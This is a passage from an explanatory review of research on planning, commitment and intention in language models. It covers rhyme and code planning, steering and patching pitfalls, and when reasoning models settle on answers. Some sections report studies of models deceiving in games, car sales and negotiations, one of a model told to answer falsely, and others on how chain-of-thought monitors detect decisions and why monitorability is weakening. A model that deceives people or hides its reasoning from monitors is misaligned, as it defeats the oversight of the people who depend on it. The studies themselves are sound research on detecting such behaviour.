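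Steering also changed the words before the rhyme. Gemma2 9B normally followed a line ending in "a bird's wing" with "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards rhymes in -ight, it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

Maar and colleagues tested whether the earlier words in the second line prepared for the rhyme by removing the first line and the last word of the second, then asking the model to fill in the missing word. Without the first line, the prompt no longer showed which rhyme the poem needed. All 23 models still supplied a word with the original rhyme more often than chance, and lines written under steering led to the new rhyme about as often as unsteered lines led to their own. The researchers conclude that implicit planning is universal in these models, even at 1 billion parameters.

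That conclusion may be too strong, because steering at the last word may simply make the model treat "wing" as a word ending in -ight. A changed second line therefore does not show that the model had already picked that line's ending. The test without the first line is better evidence, but the poem's subject could explain some of its result. After a line about the night, a model may write about darkness, and "light" is then a natural last word regardless of rhyme.

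The two studies are easier to reconcile if models prepare for the rhyme only in the last few words. In Gemma2 9B, Maar and colleagues found two attention heads that accounted for most of the steering effect in four examples, and these heads usually mattered only towards the end of the line. In some couplets, Hanna and Ameisen found features that promoted "night" just before the model wrote "in the night". Preparing this late would be enough to make the missing word easier to guess, but it would be very different from composing a whole line to end in "rabbit".

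### Planning in code

Poems are a special case because the rules of rhyme say roughly where the important word will come. Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, wanted a definition that works for any text. They call a feature a planning feature if it meets two conditions:

- It encodes a future token, meaning that this token is among those the feature promotes most strongly.
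- Suppressing the feature early changes the next token and at least one of the tokens in between, and the future token no longer appears.

If a feature encodes the future token but affects the output only just before that token, the researchers call it improvisation. They do not classify cases where the future token was already in the prompt or where suppressing the feature turned the output into nonsense.

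Given the line about the carrot, Gemma-2-2B produced "A tasty treat, a crunchy habit." No feature met both conditions. The features that promoted "habit" affected the output only at the last word, so by this definition the model had improvised the rhyme.

The researchers then studied 60 short programming tasks that the same model could solve. It planned in 13 of them and improvised in 11, and the other 36 were unclassified. In one task, the model had to sort a list of pairs by their second element. Python counts from zero, so the solution must refer to that element as "1". A feature that promoted "1" was already active when the model was about to write a comma. When the researchers suppressed this feature, the model closed the bracket instead of writing the comma, and it never wrote the "1".

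Under the second condition, suppressing a feature must change the next token, but that change alone may alter the rest of the text enough to make a later token disappear. For example, after the bracket closes, there is nowhere to put the "1". The first condition makes such coincidences less likely, but Nainani and colleagues found that some features met both conditions even though only one of the ten tokens they promoted most was related to the task. A useful comparison would be to suppress equally influential features that do not encode the future token and measure how often it also disappears.

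Plans can also be bad. Before it was trained to follow instructions, Gemma-2-2B solved all 11 improvised tasks but only 7 of the 13 planned ones. In a task about tetrahedral numbers, it had features for the "2" in the correct formula and for a minus sign that led to a wrong one. When the researchers suppressed the minus sign features, the model wrote the correct formula.

Researchers looked for planning in game-playing networks before they studied it in poems and code. Jenner's team (2024), cited by Nainani and colleagues, found that the chess program Leela Chess Zero represents good moves up to three half-moves ahead. In 2025, Bush and colleagues found that a network trained on Sokoban, a box-pushing puzzle, encodes the sequence of pushes needed to solve it. Look-ahead is easier to recognise in games because the legal moves are known and an outside program can check which ones are good.

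### Which features matter?

A probe may read a mixture of features, only some of which the model uses. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues decomposed such a probe in *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026). They told Gemma-2-9B to answer incorrectly when asked whether factual statements were true. A published probe distinguished true statements from false ones with an AUC of 0.98, using the activations just before the answer.

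The researchers broke these activations down into 16,384 features. They ranked the features once by how closely each lined up with the probe's direction, and again by how strongly a tiny change in each would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". The two rankings shared only 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, although chance alone would give about 2 shared features in the top 200.

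They then removed different sets of features and counted how many answers switched between "True" and "False". The model still always gave one of these two words, so the removals had not simply broken it.

| What the researchers removed | Answers that changed |
|---|---|
| The probe's whole direction | 18.1% |
| 16 features chosen by alignment with the probe and strength of activity | 17.6% |
| 16 features ranked highly in both lists | 12.1% |
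| The 16 features most aligned with the probe | 6.1% |
| The 16 features with the strongest predicted effect on the output | 5.4% |
| 16 random features | 0.8% |

When the researchers removed 54 features from both lists, the share of answers that changed rose to 27%. Removing features that ranked highly only for the probe shifted the probe's reading much more but changed only 6% of the answers. The probe's reading alone would therefore have made this removal look more important.

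The probe's direction as a whole did affect the answers, so the results do not mean that the probe was reading something irrelevant. Choosing features by both their alignment and how active they were had nearly three times the effect of choosing by alignment alone. But the features with the largest weights in the probe are not necessarily the ones the model uses. The second ranking was no better, perhaps because the effect of a tiny change near the current state is a poor guide to the effect of removing a feature entirely.

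Removing the features also did not make the model honest. Among 800 statements, 86 answers changed from "True" to "False" and 4 changed the other way, while accuracy fell from 40% to 33%. The features pushed the model towards saying "True", which is a much narrower role than determining whether it deceives. The study covers one layer of one model, and other probes may differ.

### What a successful push leaves open

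When steering a model along a direction in its activations reverses its decision to call a tool, this shows that the direction can influence the decision. It doesn't show that the model used that direction to make its original decision, which it may have reached in some other way.

Jacopin's experiments show how this can happen. He tried to reproduce the "green" experiment in four small models with 0.6 to 2.6 billion parameters, using prompts that ended just before the rhyme word. In six of seven combinations of model, feature set and rhyme, steering worked only at the last token of the prompt, and in the seventh it worked one token earlier. In the two strongest cases, the injected word reached probabilities of 0.48 and 0.85. Without steering, however, the injected features were completely inactive at the last token, so steering produced the word by a route that the models were not using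 on their own.

The position where steering works is also weak evidence by itself. When Jacopin injected random features, their effects were usually strongest at the last token too, because a change there feeds directly into the next word. In Claude 3.5 Haiku, however, Lindsey's team had found that steering worked at the line break and not next to the rhyme, which closeness to the output cannot explain.

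Jacopin then gave the small models a chance to plan by ending the prompt at the line break, so that they had to write the whole last line. Steering Gemma 2 2B towards "around" at the line break made "around" the first word in 703 of 720 lines. But the rhyme did not change, and a typical line was "Around the beach he soon found out." If steering had injected a plan, the plan should have lasted until the end of the line, but steering affected little beyond the next word.

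Even patching can create an effect that the model never produces by itself, if the researcher patches only one direction instead of the whole state. *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) explains how this happens, and a state with just two numbers can illustrate it. Suppose the first number differs between prompts, but no later layer uses it. The second number affects the output, but is 0 for every prompt. One prompt gives the state (1, 0) and another gives (−1, 0). Replacing the whole state (1, 0) with (−1, 0) doesn't change the output.

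Now suppose the researcher patches only along the diagonal direction (1/√2, 1/√2). The states differ by (−2, 0), and the part of this difference that lies along the diagonal is (−1, −1). Adding it to the first state gives (0, −1). The second number is now −1, which neither prompt produces, so the patch changes the output by activating a pathway that was dormant on both prompts.

This also happens in real models. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) cites a case in which patching a misleading direction reduced the gap between the scores of two possible answers by 46.7%, while patching the whole layer changed it by only 8%. It also mentions a reply that such effects can still be meaningful. They may well be for someone who wants to control a model, but the whole-layer result is the better guide to how the model normally works.

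Another difficulty is that many directions can have the same effect. Venkatesh and Kurapath (2026), in *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models*, express the point in algebra. For a small push αv, the change in the model's output scores is roughly αJv, where the matrix J describes how the scores respond to each activation. If there is another direction u for which Ju = 0, then

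αJ(v + u) = αJv

and steering with v + u works exactly as well as steering with v. Success therefore cannot tell a researcher which of the two the model uses.

In the paper's experiments, adding random perpendicular directions to a steering vector made little difference to traits such as politeness. For sentiment in Llama-3.1-8B, two methods produced vectors that pointed in largely opposite directions but had similar effects. The effects would also be similar if neither vector changed the text much, so the algebra is more convincing than this comparison.

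A failed attempt to steer the model is also ambiguous, because steering can miss information that is present. *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) describes facts that a flexible probe could identify in a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B, although a simple linear measure did not detect them. Steering with average differences fails in such cases because the direction that separates the facts does not line up with the directions that affect the output.

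### Controls, natural states and removal

The simplest way to make these experiments more convincing is to push equally hard in other directions. In Gemma 2 2B, Jacopin's random features raised the probability of the words they each promoted most to at most 0.000004, compared with 0.48 for the real feature. In one Qwen3 model, the real feature did only four times as well as the best random one, and Jacopin did not count that as evidence of a specific effect. Random directions are also a weak comparison because most of them do very little. A direction taken from another meaningful concept is a harder test.

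A second improvement is to use activations that the model has produced itself, as whole-state patching does. This rules out unnaturally strong pushes, but if the two prompts are about different things, the patched line break may carry the other poem's subject as well as its rhyme. *Where's the Plan?* and Jacopin both avoided this with prompts that were identical except for the rhyme word. As a further check at the last word of the first line, *Where's the Plan?* patched in activations from a sentence about the weather, and separately replaced the activations with zeros. In both cases, the model produced the other prompt's rhyme very rarely, if ever.

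Jacopin used such pairs to patch every layer of Gemma 2 2B at the line break. The new rhyme appeared in 11 of 1,260 lines, compared with 4 without patching, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The swapped activations did differ between the two prompts, so the line break contained some trace of the rhyme word, but the model made no detectable use of it for the rhyme. The experiment could have detected a success rate as low as about 1.4%, far below the 70% that Lindsey's team reported for Claude. Jacopin does not think this refutes the Claude result, because Claude 3.5 Haiku is a much larger model and may plan ahead even if small models don't.

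Patching can put natural activations into combinations that do not occur in ordinary use. For example, the line break may carry the sound of "fear" while the word before it is still "fright". *Where's the Plan?* therefore leaves open whether the line break in Gemma-3-27B guides normal writing or has an influence only when someone inserts a different state. The handover around layer 30 suggests that it does guide normal writing. If changing the last word no longer affects the rhyme in later layers, those layers must be getting the rhyme from somewhere else, and the line break is the obvious candidate.

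Removing the information tests normal use more directly, because it shows what the model loses without it. But many experiments that suppress a feature do more than remove it. In their couplets, Hanna and Ameisen multiplied the old rhyme's features by −3, which reverses the features' effect instead of cancelling it. Removal can also fail to show that the model uses the information if the model keeps it in two places. For example, erasing the rhyme from the line break would not affect a model that can still get it from the first line.

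Hanna and Ameisen ran a cleaner removal test on a simpler task, in which models had to continue sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is". To write "an" rather than "a", a model must already represent "accountant" before it writes the article. The 14-billion-parameter model wrote "an" in more than 80% of the cases that required it, while the smallest models always wrote "a".

Features for the coming noun, such as "accountant", were active before the models wrote the article. Setting these features to zero made the models less likely to write "an" where they had previously got it right. Multiplying them by five made "an" much more likely where the models had got it wrong, while boosting random features did not help. Most of the effect disappeared when the researchers prevented the noun features from influencing other features, so it did not come only from a direct link between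 "accountant" and "an". The model seems to work out the article from the noun. This is good evidence that it uses the information as a plan requires, although the plan covers only two words.

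## When is a language model committed to an answer or action?

Researchers can restart a language model from any point in its reasoning, so they can test for commitment more directly than in people. The results depend on how they restart the model and which runs they include.

### Forcing an answer or sampling continuations

The method that needs less computation is to cut the reasoning short. After a given sentence, the researcher closes the chain of thought, adds words such as "Therefore, the final answer is", and records the model's answer and its probability. Doing this after every sentence shows when the model could first have given its eventual answer.

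The other method, resampling, lets the model finish the text from a given sentence. The researcher repeats this many times and counts how often the text ends in the action of interest. Kortukov's team estimated propensities this way.

Forcing a model to answer immediately and resampling its continuations can give opposite results. Suppose a model that hardly ever makes a mistake is halfway through multiplying two six-digit numbers. If forced to answer now, it would have to guess. Yet nearly every continuation will reach the same product, so its propensity to give that answer is close to 1, and was from the start. In another case, a model might name option B if forced to answer, but usually find a mistake and choose D if allowed to continue. Forcing an answer shows which answer the model has ready, while resampling shows how likely each final answer is. Resampling is the better test of commitment,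 but it takes far more computing time.

*Thought Anchors* (2025), by Bogdan and colleagues, applied both methods to individual sentences. With resampling, sentences that set out a plan or dealt with uncertainty influenced the outcome more than sentences that did a calculation or recalled a fact. This is probably because once a model has chosen a method, it will do much the same calculation in every continuation, so the sentence containing the calculation has little effect on the outcome. But the model may need the result of that calculation to answer correctly when forced.

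### A sudden jump to the final answer

Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, tested three reasoning models (GPT-OSS 20B, Qwen3-14B and Gemma 4 26B) on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles and a set of graduate-level science questions. They cut each trace (the written reasoning from one run) after every sentence, forced the model to answer at that point and tracked its confidence in the answer.

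Confidence usually rose in one large step. In 3,119 traces from GPT-OSS 20B, the largest rise from one sentence to the next was typically 4.6 times as large as the second largest. The researchers call the sentence with the largest rise the "commitment boundary". Gemma 4 often reached it after 13% to 23% of its reasoning, depending on the problem set, and GPT-OSS after 43% to 68%. The models began sentences with words like "wait" and "but" about as often after the boundary as before it, so these words are a poor guide to whether the model has committed to an answer.

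To compare the text before and after the boundary, the team changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS's reasoning about competition mathematics by up to 5 in either direction. When the team changed 20% of the numbers, 61% of the answers stayed the same if the changes came before the boundary, and 95% if they came after it. When it changed half the numbers, 27% stayed the same for changes before the boundary and 72% for changes after it.

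The two tests differed in more than the location of the altered numbers. When the team altered the earlier numbers, it also removed everything after the boundary and forced an immediate answer, so the model had no chance to correct the errors. When it altered the later numbers, the model could still use the intact reasoning before them. The later text still had some influence, because altering half of its numbers changed 28% of the answers. In a mathematics problem, the boundary may simply be the sentence where the model first writes the result, which it can then copy when forced to answer.

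The researchers could identify the boundary only in hindsight. Before reaching it, the models sometimes assigned high probability to answers that they later dropped. On one set of mathematics problems, GPT-OSS gave these temporary answers an average probability of 0.69. An answer counts as final only if the model still gives it at the end, so final answers are stable partly by definition.

A fairer test is to detect the boundary while the model is still reasoning. Scalena and colleagues trained probes to tell from the activations whether the model had no answer yet, a temporary answer or its final one. When they stopped GPT-OSS's reasoning the first time the probes detected a final answer, the model kept 89% of its full-reasoning accuracy and produced 39% less reasoning text. When they waited for five such detections in a row, it kept 98% and produced 26% less. The activations therefore help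 distinguish final answers from temporary ones, but a single detection is not reliable enough to treat the answer as settled.

The team also dropped every trace in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, and those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 0.5. The boundary positions therefore describe only problems on which reasoning made a large difference. The averages leave out problems the model could have answered correctly right away, where its answer may have been settled before the first sentence.

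### Easy questions and hard ones

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Theater*, did include questions that the models could answer without reasoning. To predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS 120B to multiple-choice questions, they trained probes that could use all the activations up to a given point, forced the models to answer before they had finished reasoning, and had another language model, the monitor, read the reasoning so far. The monitor was to name an answer only if the text showed which one the model had settled on.

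On MMLU-Redux, which consists mostly of recall questions, the probes and the forced answers were already highly accurate at the start of the reasoning, while the monitor reached similar accuracy later. In 215 of 522 traces from DeepSeek-R1, the probe's confidence in an answer stayed at or above 90% from start to finish. In one of these traces, the model wrote that it needed to recall what "New World Order" meant and went through the four options three times, while the probe's confidence in one of them hardly changed.

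All three methods began near chance when predicting answers to GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, and improved at similar rates. Small models needed more reasoning for questions that were easy for large ones. The smallest version of DeepSeek-R1, with 1.5 billion parameters, started near chance even on MMLU-Redux, and its answers became predictable mainly in the second half of the reasoning.

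Boppana and colleagues call reasoning "performative" when a model is already confident of its answer but does not reveal this in the text. Forced answers are better evidence of this than probes, because they show that the model could already have answered. A probe's predictions might partly reflect how easy the question is and which option is correct, since a capable model usually picks the correct one. The monitor does not control for this, because its instructions discouraged it from working out the answer itself.

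Scalena's team found that the position of the boundary depended more on the model than on the difficulty of the problems. This may be because the team had already excluded the problems that the model could solve without reasoning, which included most of the easy ones.

### When a model starts to deceive

The studies of mathematics and science questions concern answers. Merrill and Srivastava (2026), in *The Point of No Return*, used resampling to study an action, deceiving someone else. They placed four reasoning models in five settings in which deception could pay, although no prompt told them to deceive:

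- a card game in which players can bluff about the cards they put down
- a maze in which a guide earns money for each instruction
- investment advice with a commission
- the sale of a used car with known defects
- a negotiation in which a job candidate can invent a better offer

A program labelled each outcome as honest or deceptive by comparing what the model did with the true state of the game or deal.

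The researchers kept situations in which a model was sometimes honest and sometimes deceptive, and chose one trace of each kind. They then had the model continue 50 times from selected sentences. They counted a jump towards deception when the share of deceptive continuations rose by more than 0.3 from one sentence to the next, and a jump towards honesty when it fell by more than 0.3. The position in the table is the average share of the reasoning that came before the first jump towards deception.

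| Model | Deceptive traces with a jump towards deception | Position of the jump | Honest traces with a jump towards honesty |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Distill Qwen-7B | 58.2% | 66.5% | 21.2% |
| R1-Distill Llama-8B | 40.6% | 58.4% | 34.1% |
| R1-Distill Qwen-14B | 26.1% | 65.7% | 36.5% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 16.0% | 57.3% | 71.0% |

Sampling error explains few of these jumps. With 50 continuations, the difference between two estimated shares has a standard error of at most about 0.1, so a jump of 0.3 is at least about three standard errors. The search tested about 14 sentences per trace and concentrated on where the share rose most, which makes chance jumps more likely. But even if the true propensity stayed at 0.5 throughout, only about one trace in 50 would show such a jump by chance. That is far below the overall figures, but high enough to affect the results in some individual settings. For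 example, R1-Distill Qwen-14B had a jump in only 2% of its deceptive traces from the job negotiation, and many of these could be noise.

The differences between models may partly reflect how likely each was to deceive before it began to reason. If a model deceives in 80% of its runs in some situation, the probability of deception only has to rise from 0.8 to 1 over a deceptive trace, which will often involve no jump, but it has to fall from 0.8 to 0 over an honest one. GPT-OSS had few jumps towards deception and many towards honesty, as one would expect if its initial probability of deception was usually high.

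Merrill and Srivastava needed an honest trace for comparison, so they had to exclude situations in which a model always deceives. In those situations the outcome is settled from the start, so their results don't show that models usually decide to deceive more than halfway through their reasoning. They also caution that their labels track deceptive actions, not intent. In the maze, they counted any move off the shortest path as deceptive, even if the guide had made a mistake.

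### Why the average climbs towards the action

Selecting a language model's traces by how they end creates the same problem as aligning brain recordings to a movement. In the accumulator model, this alignment produces a signal that climbs smoothly before any decision is made. Researchers can calculate the exact size of the effect for language models.

Suppose a model runs many times on the same prompt. Let p₀ be its propensity to perform some action before it starts to write, and pₖ its propensity after step k of a particular run. Over all runs, the average of pₖ stays at p₀, because new text can make the action more likely in some runs only if it makes it less likely in others. A run with propensity pₖ goes on to perform the action with probability pₖ, so runs with a high propensity make up more than their share of those that end in the action. The average over those runs therefore weights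 each value of pₖ by pₖ itself:

E[pₖ | action] = E[pₖ²] / p₀

Suppose that p₀ is 0.5 and the first sentence changes it to 0.7 or 0.3 with equal chance. Out of 1,000 runs, 500 go up, and 350 of these end in the action. The other 500 go down, and 150 of these end in the action. The average propensity after the first sentence, among the 500 runs that end in the action, is

(350 × 0.7 + 150 × 0.3) / 500 = 0.58

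The formula gives the same result, because the average of 0.49 and 0.09 is 0.29, and 0.29 divided by 0.5 is 0.58. Among the runs that do not end in the action, the average is 0.42.

The average over runs that end in the action can only stay level or rise with each step. Because the average of pₖ over all runs is p₀, the formula can also be written as

E[pₖ | action] = p₀ + Var(pₖ) / p₀

All runs start with the same propensity, so the variance is initially zero. Each further sentence can spread the runs out but can't, on average, bring them closer together, because the expected next propensity always equals the current one.

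The climb in propensity can be misleading. For example, if the propensity starts at 0.5 and goes up or down by 0.1 with equal chance at every step, nothing is settled until it reaches 1 or 0, which takes 25 steps on average.

| Steps taken | Average propensity in runs that end in the action | Share of those runs already settled |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0% |
| 1 | 0.52 | 0% |
| 5 | 0.60 | 6% |
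| 10 | 0.69 | 22% |
| 20 | 0.81 | 53% |

The average begins to rise at the first step, but after five steps 94% of the runs could still have gone the other way, so a rising average is not evidence that the model committed early. A more informative analysis would report how many runs had a propensity close to 1 at each step and include the runs that ended differently.

Averaging also hides sudden changes in individual traces. In Boppana's study, predictions of the answers to GPQA-Diamond improved gradually, while Scalena's team found sudden jumps on questions from the same set. The studies used different models, but their results need not conflict, because the average over many traces will rise smoothly if each trace jumps once, at a different point.

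### What a jump in a single trace shows

Averaging cannot produce a jump in a single trace, so jumps need a different interpretation. Suppose resampling estimates a model's propensity to deceive at 0.4 before a certain sentence and 0.9 after it. The 0.4 is an average over everything the model might write next, so some other sentences would have led to a propensity below 0.4. The model could therefore still have gone either way just before the sentence, and the random sampling of that sentence's words largely decided the outcome.

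This conclusion is stronger than any that brain recordings allow, because in a person some unrecorded process might already have settled the choice. A language model's later output depends only on the text so far and the random draws, apart from small variations in the hardware. If 50 continuations of the same text split evenly, no hidden decision in the activations can have fixed the outcome.

A jump does not have to end in commitment. A rise in propensity from 0.1 to 0.45 counts as a jump by Merrill and Srivastava's definition, but most continuations would still be honest. A jump shows commitment only if the propensity also ends up close to 1. A model can also become committed without a jump, through many small steps or because the prompt had already settled the outcome. Depending on the model, 42% to 84% of the deceptive traces had no jump of this size.

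In some traces, the sentence with the jump seems to announce the decision. Merrill and Srivastava showed people 100 excerpts from deceptive traces, with and without that sentence. Without it, a majority predicted that the model would deceive in 26 of the excerpts and found the rest unclear. With it, a majority predicted deception in 79. In such cases, a monitor that reads the reasoning would often detect the decision with little delay, unlike on easy multiple-choice questions, where the answer was ready long before it appeared in the text.

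Recognising the jumps automatically was harder. Merrill and Srivastava trained classifiers on four settings and tested them on the fifth. Classifiers that used word frequencies had AUCs of at most 0.54, probably because deception in a card game uses such different words from deception in a car sale. Classifiers that used the model's activations at the end of the sentence had AUCs of 0.65 to 0.71, and adding measures of which earlier text the model was drawing on raised the best result to 0.76. The jumps therefore share some pattern across settings, but the classifiers would not be reliable enough to tell whether the model had just become committed at a particular sentence.

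### Answers that can still change

An answer may be easy to read from a model's activations and still change later. In one of Boppana's examples, DeepSeek-R1 was asked what a line of Python code would print. After it had considered each option, the probe assigned 90% probability to the answer that would be right in Python 2. At the 38th step of its reasoning, the model considered that the question was about Python 3, and both its text and the probe's prediction switched to a different answer.

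Such changes are possible partly because a model may not rely on the value that a probe can read. Dalton (2026), in *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models*, studied this with additions that involve carries. In 47 + 38, for example, the units add to 15, so a 1 carries over to the tens. The study compared successive training stages of Olmo-3-7B-Instruct, and probes could read the carries about equally well in an early version and in the final one.

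Dalton then tried to change the carries, using pairs of problems in which a successful change should alter one digit of the answer and leave the others alone. Patching in the activations from the other problem did not produce the expected answer in any of 64 test pairs. A method that learned which part of the activations to swap succeeded in 1.6% of cases with the early version and 12.5% with the final one. The model may still use the carries, since they may be stored in a form that these methods could not change, but being able to read their values does not show that they determine the answer.

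The written reasoning did have an effect, though a simple test would not always reveal it. Dalton blocked the model's access to individual steps of its own text as it continued writing. Blocking a step that used a carry did little more harm than blocking a random step. Blocking that step together with the one that had calculated the carry changed the relevant digit more often than blocking a random pair, but the difference was clear only in the final version. Each step seemed dispensable on its own because the model could recover the same information from the neighbouring step.

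Dalton suggests that part of a long chain of thought may serve to check results and recover from mistakes. The study did not track whether the model revised its early answers, so this explanation is untested. If it is right, tests that cut the reasoning short will underestimate the value of checking. For example, a model might have the right answer halfway through in 95 of 100 runs and correct the other five by checking. Cutting off the second half would change only five answers, so that half would look almost useless even though it had corrected every mistake.

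The experiment in which Cox's team swapped in subtly mistaken reasoning is more direct evidence that a readable answer can still be overturned.

### Testing against new reasons

A propensity close to 1 shows what will happen if nothing new comes up. Suppose a model is arranging a trip, and 98% of continuations from a certain sentence end with it booking the 9:15 train. Then the user writes that the meeting has moved to the afternoon. If nearly all continuations now choose a later train, the booking was predictable but the model was still responsive to reasons against it. If most still book the 9:15, the model was committed in a much stronger sense. Resampling without the user's new message can't distinguish these cases, because it gives 98% in both.

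To tell them apart, researchers could insert the same message at different points in the reasoning and resample from each. The last point at which the message usually changes the outcome would correspond to the point, roughly 200 ms before a movement, after which a person can no longer hold still. Researchers would also need to insert an irrelevant message of similar length as a control, because any interruption might disturb the model's reasoning.

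Suppose a model is booking a train to a meeting. How late a new message could still stop it would depend on the message. A direct instruction to stop might work until the model had written the whole booking command, while a hint that the meeting might move could lose its effect much earlier. A claim that a model is committed should therefore specify what kinds of new information would not change what it does. How it would respond to obstacles needs a separate test. If the booking site returns an error, the model might try again, choose another train or give up, and how likely it was to book the train before the error does not show which of these it would do.

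For answers, the closest test of this kind is the altered numbers in Scalena's study, but these introduced errors instead of reasons. For actions, Merrill and Srivastava took cases with a high propensity to deceive and steered R1-Distill Qwen-7B towards honesty for 50 tokens, starting just before the sentence with the jump. The average share of deceptive continuations across the five settings fell from 63.0% to 51.9%. They point out that the model could still turn to deception after the steering stopped. The small effect may mean that the tendency to deceive persisted, or only that the steering was too weak or too short.

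When a language model acts as an agent, it produces only the text of a command, and other software carries it out. If that software checks each command before running it, it can refuse to delete a file even after the model has written the complete command. An operator may therefore be able to prevent an action long after the model has become committed to it.

### Decisions without written reasoning

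Methods that cut or continue the text work best when a model does its reasoning in the text. The UK AI Security Institute, a government research body, warned in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems easy to monitor are weakening. According to 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news report on these findings, GPT-6 Astra solved mathematics problems without written working, including problems estimated to take strong competition students about 40 minutes. Models tested earlier could only do this with problems estimated to take those students about 6 minutes or less.

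The trend is likely to continue. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (2026) found that models reason better without a chain of thought if their initial training has made them better at predicting text, and that some changes to the network's design also help. Developers aim for better text prediction anyway. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026), the technical report behind the institute's warning, says that some of the properties are weakening faster than the researchers had expected.

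A model's ability to solve problems without written working limits what can be learned from its text, even if the model doesn't usually decide that way when it is free to write. Cutting its reasoning short on such a problem will show only that the answer was available at the first sentence. Scalena's team would have dropped the problem from its analysis, so as models improve, the team's method will apply to fewer of the problems that people can solve.

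Resampling from the end of the prompt would still show that the outcome was settled, because nearly every run would end the same way. It would not show which part of the computation settled it, since there would be no written steps between the prompt and the decision. Researchers would have to look in the network's layers for the steps that settled it, and outsiders can do that only for models with public weights.

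## When does a plan count as an intention?

A system can be committed to an action without intending it. A woman who has forgotten that there is an umbrella in her bag will carry it to work, but she does nothing in order to get it there. Similarly, if a language model lies in 98% of the continuations of a certain sentence, the lie is predictable, but the model may not be trying to mislead anyone. Philosophers disagree about what else would make the lie intentional.

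### Being settled on a plan

On Michael Bratman's account, intentions are the building blocks of plans and differ from wishes in three ways. First, people tend not to reconsider an intention once they have formed it. A woman who has decided to take the 9:15 train stops comparing trains unless she learns something relevant. Second, having the intention prompts her to think about means, such as when to leave home and where to buy a ticket. Third, it rules out incompatible options, so she turns down an invitation to breakfast at nine.

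Researchers could test an AI system for each of these features. They could give it weak reasons to change course, then strong ones. If it has an intention, it would keep to its plan when the reasons are weak but reconsider when they are strong. They could also alter the goal inside the network and see whether the system's preparations change to match. Finally, they could offer the system something attractive that would keep it from reaching the goal, and see whether it declines.

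An example from Bratman's *Two Faces of Intention* shows that people can aim at something without intending it. Someone plays two video games at once, one with each hand, and tries to hit a target in each. She knows the games are linked so that she can't hit both targets. If she hits the first, she hits it intentionally, since she was trying to. But she can't rationally have intended to hit it, because she would also have had to intend to hit the second, and she knew she couldn't hit both. An AI agent working on two incompatible solutions at once may be in the same position. A probe could find either solution in its activations even though the agent had settled on neither.

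Alfred Mele emphasizes that someone who intends to do something is settled on doing it. Having a plan is not enough, because a crime writer can work out in detail how to rob a bank without intending to rob one. Likewise, a language model's activations may represent a course of action only because a user has described it or a character in a story is following it. Showing that a model intends to carry out a plan therefore requires evidence that it is settled on doing so, as well as evidence that it represents the plan.

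### Explaining conduct by goals

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that a system has beliefs and goals, by definition, if people can usefully and extensively predict its behaviour by assuming that it does. He did not look for a particular inner state. For example, people predict a chess computer's moves by assuming that it wants to win and knows where the pieces are, which works far better than tracing its circuits. Dennett called this approach the "intentional stance".

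In *Can AI systems have free will?* (2025), Christian List thinks this makes agency depend too much on the observer. He treats a good explanation in terms of goals as evidence that a system really is an agent, especially if no other explanation works as well. Similarly, he says, a driving licence is evidence that someone can drive, but it is not the ability itself. List sees good reasons to regard many AI systems as agents with beliefs and desires, though he does not try to settle whether any current system has free will.

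His account also requires that a system's goals and intentions make a difference to what it does. If a committee member intends to vote yes, she raises her arm at the right moment. The intention controls the action only if she would not have raised her arm without it, and would also have raised it with the same intention in other, similar circumstances. The exact pattern of activity in her brain fails the first condition, because without it a slightly different pattern could have carried the same intention, and her arm would still have gone up.

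Experiments on language models have mostly tested the first condition, by removing a feature and checking whether the action disappears. Testing the second requires finding the same state in varied situations and checking whether the action follows in each. A direction in the activations that changes a model's behaviour on only one kind of prompt is a poor candidate for an intention.

Explanations in terms of goals can also be too easy to give. Saying that a thermostat wants the room to be at 20 degrees predicts nothing beyond what its switch already explains. To support the claim that a system has a goal, the explanation should correctly predict the system's behavior in new circumstances where a simpler explanation, such as habit, would fail.

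### The outcomes that give a reason to act

Ward and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, define intention by the outcomes that give an agent its reasons for acting as it does. In simplified form, suppose that an agent chooses action a over action b because a has the higher expected payoff, V(a) > V(b). Now imagine that some outcome o of action a will happen even if the agent chooses b. If

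V(b, with o guaranteed) ≥ V(a)

then the agent no longer has a reason to prefer a, so it chose a for the sake of o.

Suppose a card player with a weak hand claims to hold an ace, hoping that her opponent will give up. He gives up in six rounds out of ten, and she loses the other four. If she says nothing, she wins only two. But if he were going to give up in the same six rounds whatever she said, she would win at least six without the claim, so making it would have no advantage. By this definition, she therefore made the claim in order to get her opponent to give up.

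The same calculation shows that she intended to deceive him. If he believed she had an ace even without the claim, he would give up just as often, and she would again do as well by staying silent. So his false belief is part of what she is trying to bring about. Suppose the claim also annoys him. If he were going to be annoyed anyway, she would still win only two rounds out of ten by staying silent, so the claim would still be worth making. His annoyance is therefore a side effect, even if she knew it would happen.

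When an action serves two purposes, guaranteeing one may not make the alternative action as good, so the calculation must also cover combinations of outcomes. Ward and colleagues also correct an earlier definition by Joseph Halpern and Max Kleiman-Weiner. In one of their examples, an algorithm recommends videos to keep a user watching. The earlier definition implied that the algorithm intends the user to watch only if the user falls asleep, which is backwards. Under the new definition, an agent does not intend outcomes it cannot influence.

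The calculation needs the agent's payoffs, which researchers can't read directly from a language model. They can still describe a situation in which the outcome is guaranteed and see whether the model chooses differently. The definition is also less demanding than Bratman's. A simple chess program that looks one move ahead could satisfy it, even though it makes no plans that it later has to keep to.

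### Is there a state to find?

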